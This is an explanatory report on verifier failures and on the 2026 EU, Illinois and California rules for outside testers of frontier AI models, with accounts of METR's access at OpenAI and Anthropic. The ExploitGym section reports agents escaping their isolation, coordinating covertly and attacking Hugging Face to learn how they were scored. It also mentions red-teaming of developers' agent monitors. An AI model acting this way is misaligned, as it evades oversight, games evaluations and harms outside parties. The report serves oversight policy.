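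The DoD Inspector General blamed the Pentagon for not checking The Cyber AB's work. The Pentagon received the authorisation records but did not review them for accuracy. It planned to rely on The Cyber AB's future compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. The contract did not require that compliance until December 2026 at the earliest, and The Cyber AB continued to authorise firms in the meantime.

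The Pentagon agreed to have all the firms reauthorised before they began official assessments, and its new rules require whoever does quality assurance to be a certified assessor. It would not require The Cyber AB to check employment records. Five of the ten recommendations were still disputed when the audit came out. The 11 firms were not a statistical sample, so the error rates may not hold for the other 37. The audit found poor vetting of assessment firms, but the Inspector General did not look for contractors that had passed when they should have failed, so any resulting harm is unknown.

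### Secrets lost by regulators

In late 2020, while the European Medicines Agency was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines, intruders broke into one of its computer applications. They copied documents about Covid-19 medicines and vaccines, including parts of Pfizer and BioNTech's submission. The agency announced the attack on 9 December, less than two weeks before it recommended approval of the companies' vaccine. Some of the documents, including emails, appeared online in January 2021, and the agency warned that the thieves had altered some of the emails in ways that could damage trust in vaccines.

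The BMJ, a medical journal that received copies, reported that officials had worried because the share of intact RNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, fell from about 78% in clinical trial batches to 55% in some commercial ones. The companies later satisfied the regulators on this point. Such figures show how well a new manufacturing process works, which competitors would want to know. Pfizer and BioNTech had to submit them, and their own security could not protect the agency's copy. Dutch police investigated because the agency is in Amsterdam, but nobody is publicly known to have been convicted.

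Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the FDA, had access through his job to an internal database that tracked applications for new drugs. Between 2006 and 2011 he traded shares ahead of 27 announcements about drug approvals, using accounts in other people's names, including his elderly mother's. He bought shares when he expected an approval and bet against the company when he expected a refusal, making more than $3.7 million in profits and avoided losses.

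Investigators traced the well-timed trades to Liang and put monitoring software on his work computer, which recorded him looking up an application shortly before he traded. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud and to making false statements by leaving the accounts off his financial disclosure forms. In 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to give up the money. The FDA's conflict-of-interest checks had depended on those forms, which employees fill in themselves. The companies' manufacturing processes apparently stayed secret, but Liang exploited his knowledge of the agency's forthcoming decisions, which a rule written only to protect trade secrets might not cover.

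The accounting firm KPMG obtained secret plans for inspections of its own audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American audit firms by re-examining a sample of their audits, much as the Gujarat researchers back-checked pollution readings. KPMG had done badly in these inspections, and in 2015 it hired a Board employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Over the next two years, KPMG received further lists of audits due for inspection from a Board employee who hoped to get a job at the firm. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review the selected audits and improve the files before the inspectors saw them.

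A back-check is useful because the auditor doesn't know which work it will cover. Once the list of selected audits leaked, good results on those audits were weak evidence of the quality of the rest. The scheme ended in February 2017, when a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the new list and reported the leak. KPMG informed the regulators and dismissed several people. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff in internal training exams.

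Prosecutors charged six people, and some went to prison. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the convictions after a federal appeals court ruled in a different case that a government agency's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws. A law that explicitly made leaking inspection plans a crime would have been a firmer basis for the charges.

### Why the checks failed

In PIP's factory and the Chinese oilfields, the fault was in a physical object, but the verifier's procedure let it approve the object mainly through documents. The Cyber AB did the same on a smaller scale when it accepted an email address as evidence of a job. Checking documents works well against honest mistakes, because an honest company's papers describe what is really there, but it is weak against fraud, because the company controls both the papers and the object. Sponsors in China that had passed a verification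 withdrew their applications when threatened with a visit.

The evaluators already had the chips and their source code, so more access would not have helped. They had no reason to look in the right place. Evaluators mostly work through a list of requirements and known attacks, so a flaw outside the list can pass every time the vendor submits the product. The Masaryk researchers started from an open question, whether a key's origin could be determined from the key itself. Academic researchers can spend years on such a question without finding anything, but a laboratory working for a fee usually cannot.

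None of these faults was exposed by the verifier responsible for finding it. The people who found them could get evidence without the audited party's permission, from public keys, a smart card anyone could buy, satellite pictures or surgeons' records. In the case of The Cyber AB, an inspector general had a right to see the files. Trade secrecy prevents many of these kinds of access. If Infineon's chips had been available only to their evaluators, the timing flaw might still be undiscovered.

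The German agency and the Pentagon also did little to check the verifiers themselves. Both had the power to investigate the reports they received, but they ordinarily accepted them. Each could point to an accredited firm or an international standard as a reason not to repeat the work. Relying on these is a sensible way to save effort as long as someone at a higher level checks at least a sample.

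Insiders and outside hackers require different protections. Liang and the Board's employees had lawful access, so background checks and passwords would not have stopped them. Access logs can expose such insiders, but only if someone compares the logs with their share trades or job applications. Criminal penalties may also deter employees with careers to lose, but they probably deter foreign hackers much less. Against hackers, it matters more how many copies of a secret exist and how much of it is stored in one system. The European Medicines Agency had to hold applications from competing companies, which made it a more valuable target than any one company.

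### Known failures are a biased sample

Undetected failures are missing from this list, and some failures are much easier to detect than others. Suppose verifiers in an open regime miss 10 faults and outsiders later find half of them, while verifiers in a more secretive regime miss 100 and outsiders find one in twenty. Each regime would have five known failures, although verifiers in the second missed ten times as many faults.

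The cases above fit this pattern. Two involve chips on open sale, and another involves a product that ruptured inside patients. None involves an auditor of a classified weapons programme, which could mean that those auditors do well or that nobody can report their failures. The leaks became known because somebody published the files, made suspicious profits or confessed to a colleague. If a competitor quietly copied a drying temperature from a stolen inspection report, the leak could go unnoticed.

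Successes are even harder to count. The public record omits the flaws that cryptographic laboratories get vendors to fix, and when a plant cleans up because it expects an inspector, nothing records what it would otherwise have done. A list of scandals leaves out both these successes and the undetected failures, so nobody knows whether it makes verification look better or worse than it is.

Unusually, investigators examined nearly all of the Chinese oilfield projects, and they became suspicious of 45 out of 66, or about two-thirds. This figure cannot be applied to verifiers in general, because it comes from a single scheme in a country where the regulator could not inspect, and because a suspicion is not proof. But a count of the cases the regulator knew about in the autumn of 2023 would have included only one bad project.

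## The 2026 laws on outside testers of frontier models

In 2026 the European Union, Illinois and California all adopted rules for outsiders who test frontier models or audit their developers. The rules differ most in who can limit what the outsider sees. When the European Commission evaluates a model, it decides how much access its testers need. In Illinois, a developer can require its auditor to read all materials on site and take no notes away.

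### Evaluations by the European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. The Commission can do so to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check a developer's compliance with the Act when the information the Commission has requested is not enough. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a developer does not give access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

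Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission issues a decision for each of these evaluations that needs access to the model, stating what the developer must provide, how and by when. This can include the model's weights and source code, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can also include every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can set a minimum speed so that a developer cannot technically comply while making the model too slow to test.

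The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Sending a model questions may be enough to test whether it refuses to help build a bomb, but testers may need its internal states to look for signs that it hides its abilities. The regulation does not specify whether testers who need the weights get a copy or examine them on the developer's machines, so the Commission can decide case by case.

The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to answer them, much as KPMG improved its files after learning which audits the inspectors would check. But logs can help catch a dishonest tester. Investigators built their case against Liang, the FDA chemist, partly by recording what he looked up at work. The articles on access and experts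 do not require the Commission to keep its own log, and without one a leak would be hard to trace.

Article 68 of the EU AI Act requires the experts to be independent of every AI developer, not only the one under evaluation. The Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources they share with developers, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has already carried out evaluations for the Commission, the nearest thing in the regulation to a rotation rule. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert, so the Commission has some room to appoint a specialist who recently tested a rival's model. It may need to, since few people can learn to test frontier models without working with a developer.

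The Commission can also draw experts from its scientific panel, whose rules appear in SpringLex's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). Panel members may not have a job or contract with a developer that could affect their independence.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has suitable information security protocols, or access to them. Experts must keep what they learn confidential. Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets, including source code, and binds everyone involved in applying the Act. Experts must also observe the professional secrecy that the EU treaties impose on officials, which continues after they leave. The regulation does not require a background investigation, as a security clearance would.

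A developer can object in writing to an expert it thinks does not meet the Act's criteria, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the criteria are not met. It may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets, or whose circumstances change enough to put their independence in serious doubt. The dismissal clause cites the wrong paragraph for developers' objections, but this drafting error is unlikely to matter much.

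The European Commission can find experts through an open call, which it can also use to build a standing list, or through ordinary public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. No separate accreditation body assesses any of them, so the Commission both approves the verifiers and enforces the law, as the Air Resources Board does in California's carbon market. The developer neither chooses nor pays the experts. A 2025 Commission regulation provides for panel members to receive adequate pay for tasks its AI Office requests.

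The regulation also protects secrets when the Commission is preparing a fine. The developer is entitled to see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets, but it gets redacted copies. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts acting for the developer can usually read the full versions, as long as they do not pass them on. If they join the developer or another company in its markets within three years of the investigation, the Commission must be told.

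These powers are broad, but nothing obliges the Commission to use them on any particular model.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers routine outside testing. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing.

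The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier than an earlier one whose level of risk was accepted. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer still decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it must account for the extra uncertainty.

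The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the AI Office. The evaluator needs relevant expertise and security protocols, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it has to see. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and is free from the developer's control. It does not specify how much paid work makes an evaluator financially dependent, whereas California's carbon rules compare a verifier's other income from a client with the proposed fee.

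Developers are to give evaluators "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activations, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and a version with as few safeguards as possible, to show what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. This restriction serves the same purpose as the Commission's power to switch off logging.

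In practice the developer is the first to judge what access is adequate. It must consider the security risks of deeper access and check the backgrounds of contractors who could reach unreleased weights. But it must also tell the AI Office what access it gave, so the regulator should at least be able to see an unreasonable limit.

An earlier draft of the Code went further and expected developers to give evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that this went far beyond the usual practice of admitting selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. The final wording is closer to the submission's position.

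Once a model is on the market, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to a version with minimal safeguards. This requirement does not apply to models that are no riskier than an earlier model that was accepted. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Neither Illinois nor California gives outside testers a comparable right to publish.

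### Illinois: a compulsory audit on the developer's terms

Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. That made Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, confirms that California and New York have no equivalent. The annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

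The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, not whether its models are safe. The Act mainly requires the developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Suppose a developer promises in its plan to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above a certain level. The auditor must find out whether the developer ran the test and acted on the result. It does not have to repeat the test or decide whether the level was too high, but it must assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

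The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no authority approves the choice. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, so this can continue indefinitely.

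The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents it has published with redactions. The Act does not mention weights or a right to run tests on the model. An auditor checking compliance could ask for either, but would have to show why documents and test records were not enough.

The developer may impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act's examples are on-premise review, confidentiality requirements, and limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing material. The Act does not require these protocols to be proportionate or require any official to approve them. A protocol that made the audit impossible would presumably conflict with the duty to provide access, but the auditor would have to raise the problem with the developer,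 which pays the auditor.

Only the attorney general can enforce the audit requirement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act lists failing to have an audit as a violation but does not separately list obstructing the auditor. To penalize obstruction, the attorney general would have to argue that an obstructed audit is not the audit the Act requires. The penalties apply to developers, and the Act sets none for an auditor that does poor work or leaks a secret.

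The developer receives the auditor's report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses the redactions, but must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact the copy they receive too. Under the FDA's scheme for private inspections of device plants, by contrast, the inspector sends the report to the agency and the plant at the same time.

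### California: approved auditors and no duty to hire one

Two California bills on AI auditors became law on 9 September 2026. California plans to approve auditors, but it does not require developers to hire them. Illinois does require audits, though it does not approve the auditors.

The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". This designation is the closest of the 2026 American rules to accreditation, because a public authority would formally recognise an auditor's expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider, among other things, the auditor's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the fee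 does not depend on the result.

The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, and it has to consider cybersecurity lapses as one of the grounds. But security is not among the minimum criteria for designation. Unless the agency adds it, an auditor could be designated without showing that it can keep secrets, then lose its status for mishandling them. By contrast, the Pentagon's scheme for contractors' computer systems requires assessment firms to pass a security assessment themselves.

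SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated auditor. A developer may still have a reason to hire one, because a court hearing a claim that its AI caused harm can consider an audit done under the state's standards, though the audit does not settle the case. An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, the agency instead consults working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

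The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a state register before selling or carrying out such an audit. To register, an auditor pays a fee, describes its services and methods, and lists any accreditations it has. It does not have to pass an examination, and the state must disclose that registration is not an endorsement. The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors that break the rules.

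AB 1405 has several rules on independence:

- An auditor may not check work that it did for the client.
- For 12 months after leaving a developer, a former employee may not audit matters for which they had significant responsibility there.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while taking part in its audit.

Earlier versions of the law also barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version does not. An auditor can therefore start negotiating for a job with the developer the day after the audit ends, and may already hope for one during the audit. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own professional standards instead.

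The legislature also dropped a duty of confidentiality that had appeared in earlier versions. The remaining clause on disclosure protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's violations to state officials, but not those who want to warn the public about a dangerous model. Developers will therefore have to protect their secrets mainly through contracts and ordinary trade secret law. Those protections matter because the auditor must keep the evidence for its findings for at least ten years. An Illinois developer could forbid its auditor to keep any evidence, so it might be hard to satisfy both states with a single audit.

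The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor, a requirement that would be useful elsewhere. However, the law makes the auditor give this report only to the company it audited, so a regulator or customer may not learn about the gaps.

Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asked a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether the state should set up a framework for such verification organisations and, if so, whether to license them. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes these organisations, called Virginia the first state to advance the idea through legislation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the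 study works as intended. The coalition campaigns for AI legislation, and its staff advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones.

### Federal promises and an unpublished framework

The Great American AI Act, a proposed federal law, is still a draft, and the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements instead. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced AI models, and they finished it by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but would not release it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

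The public therefore cannot check who tests the models, what the testers may see or how they protect it. As Semafor pointed out, a company that was not at the briefing may have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar complaint. There may be good reasons to hide particular test questions, but they don't explain why the rules on access and independence should be secret too.

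On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a two-page White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

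The accord does not define "independent". A signatory could hire a firm that depends on it for most of its income, or one that helped design the controls, and still claim to have kept its promise. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who counts as an auditor would probably bring her company business. Her question is still fair because the accord names no accreditation body.

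*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They may therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors will apply.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of compliance with its own Act, but only if the federal document requires audits at least about as strict. The accord is unlikely to qualify in its present form.

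### Should developers be able to restrict access?

The main argument for giving developers this power is that they have the most to lose from a leak and know their own systems best. No fine or court order can reliably bring back stolen weights. The break-in at the European Medicines Agency showed that regulators are not obviously safer custodians, and any copy they held would give thieves another target. A developer that can insist on testing at its own premises and on its own equipment may also be willing to show testers more.

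A developer that can set limits on an audit can use them to hide a fault. American drug law deals with this risk by making a factory's drugs illegal if the factory limits an inspection without good reason. The Illinois Act lets the developer set limits and leaves a dissatisfied auditor with few options. The auditor can describe in its report what information it reviewed, or it can resign and lose the fee.

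A ban on notes harms an audit far more than a requirement to review documents on the developer's premises. On-premises review protects the secret and mostly adds time and travel for the auditor. Without notes, an auditor cannot easily compare documents read on different days, and nobody can check its work later. Carbon verifiers have to keep a file so that their work can be checked. A developer could protect the secret nearly as well by allowing notes and locking them in a safe on its premises, but the Illinois Act does not require this.

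The Commission's approach prevents a self-interested developer from controlling access, but the Commission could ask for more access than it can safely handle. Its own experts would then have the weights, and it would have the power to switch off the developer's logs. None of these laws requires an independent body to approve the developer's limits before testing starts.

| | Commission evaluations | EU Code of Practice | Illinois | California |
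|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the check compulsory? | If the Commission orders it | For signatories, with exceptions | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Who chooses the tester? | Commission | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who approves the tester? | Commission | Nobody, but the developer must justify its choice | Nobody | State agency, if the auditor seeks designation |
| What can the tester see? | Anything the evaluation needs, including weights | "Adequate" access, including internal states where appropriate | Materials needed to check compliance | Whatever the developer agrees to |
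| Who can restrict access? | Commission | Developer, which must report the access it gave | Developer | Developer |
| Main test of independence | Ties to any developer, including contracts in at least the past 12 months | No financial, operational or management dependence | No financial interest, and no fee tied to the result | No compromising ties, and no fee tied to the result for designated auditors |
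| What protects the secret? | Legal duty of secrecy and a security check before appointment | Confidentiality agreement and security protocols | Conditions set by the developer | Mainly contracts, with loss of designation possible after a security lapse |

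## What outside testers of frontier models have been given so far

Outsiders have examined frontier models mostly because developers let them. The first audits under the Illinois Act are more than a year away, and the European Commission gained its power to demand access only in August 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers typically grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Much of the public record comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and usually describes the conditions it worked under.

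### Access by invitation

In 2025 METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded that it did not pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research, spreading copies of itself or carrying out sabotage. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR was unusually open about the non-disclosure agreement and legal review that constrained it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute and the independent testing organisation Apollo Research got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

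Less is public about testing for the US government. The White House has not published its framework for voluntary reviews, so outsiders cannot tell what access it offers to testers such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might deliberately cause harm. According to its own summary (2026), METR tested internal models, read the reasoning they wrote before answering and produced a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no other control over the text.

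The table compares this pilot with three later arrangements.

| | Time | Access | What the developer could remove from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four developers | Four weeks in early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Non-public evidence it did not approve |
| OpenAI incident inquiry | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers | Any non-public information |
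| Study of research speed at Anthropic | Eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic's terms of October 2026 | Ongoing | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Information in preset categories |

METR has also tried to defeat the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. According to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, one employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, and another spent three weeks doing it at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both attempts found new vulnerabilities, which suggests that a few weeks inside a company are useful, though nobody ran the same tests from outside for comparison.

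### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored.

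These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood carried out the inquiry at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The inquiry could not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

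At first, OpenAI offered the investigators two days on site and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check was useful, but it relied on messages that OpenAI had also supplied.

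The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR had to request each dataset, whereas an FDA inspector can examine a drug factory's batch records without first asking the company to compile them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. METR could describe the terms of the inquiry and warn readers if something important was missing, and it reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the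 same day. METR had not seen that account beforehand.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. But METR called the inquiry an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period. Both views can be right, because OpenAI gave more than any law required but still set the limits of the inquiry.

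### Free computing and the next invitation

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They were too long for three people to read them all, so AI agents did most of the reading. OpenAI also controlled how fast the agents could work, and raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute at METR's request.

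The credits are probably a smaller threat to METR's independence than a fee of the same size. They don't pay salaries, and METR relies on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and the $400,000 in credits is less than 1% of that. METR could have afforded the computing, but it might have had trouble buying it elsewhere without sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to another company. The credits made METR dependent on OpenAI for computing, which is a different problem from depending on it for income.

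METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did the agents that produced 122 of the transcripts. A model might miss faults it shares with the agents it is studying, or judge those faults leniently. METR did not report such leniency, but it found that its agents made errors and warned that their biases had probably influenced its own impressions. Staff checked samples by hand, though the material was hard to interpret. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a good check.

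METR also depends on developers to invite it back. To its credit, it discloses in a footnote that it was conscious its report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Disclosure does not remove the pressure, however. METR is funded by donors and has no paying client to keep, but losing access would end this part of its work.

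### Inside Anthropic

METR's longest stay so far was at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used internal data on computing, headcount and AI use to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

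In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, which is more than a buyer learns from a cryptographic module's certificate.

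METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the company's report and publicly disagrees with the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. One such disagreement does not establish that METR is independent, but it is good evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever it sees.

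In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six researchers, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

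Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because it is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator's examiners.

Anthropic has also partnered with the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may have a commercial interest in reassuring them.

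### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should get only the minimum information they need, and that developers should protect training data and model weights. It says assessors should show they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. Assessors may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if the methods reveal the developer's secrets or rely on systems it cannot safely share.

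The Forum also says that thorough replication takes time and computing power, and that few people combine skill in testing models with expertise in a field such as biological weapons. It regards outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, to be used where appropriate.

Attackers have targeted outside testers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a later incident, had systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions resemble the need-to-know rule for classified work, but METR designed them itself.

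The minimum-information principle is sensible for secrets unrelated to the question, but neither side may know in advance what the question requires. The first 285 transcripts might have looked like enough, but the larger set substantially changed METR's account. A developer that applies the principle strictly would need some way to widen access during the work, as OpenAI did voluntarily.

### Three levels of access

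Charnock and colleagues tried to give developers and testers a common vocabulary. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time available, then combine the first two into three levels. They think these levels correspond to the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
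|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. At AL1, she asks the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. If the model refuses or answers badly, she may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

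Grey-box access (AL2) lets a tester see some of the model's internals, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) or the probabilities it gave to possible words. With those probabilities, the tester can see whether a correct answer was almost as likely as the wrong one the model gave. She would also get substantial information about the model, possibly including how the developer ran its own tests.

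At AL3, a tester can work with the whole model and retrain it on new examples. She could train away its refusals and repeat the questions to find out what someone who stole the weights might get from it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL3 could also suit cases where technical tools give her this access without exposing the weights.

Each increase in access gives away more information. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. A tester who can retrain the model may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms, and they think technical and legal safeguards can probably control these risks. They infer this largely from practice in other industries, which do not publish the leak rates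 needed to test the inference.

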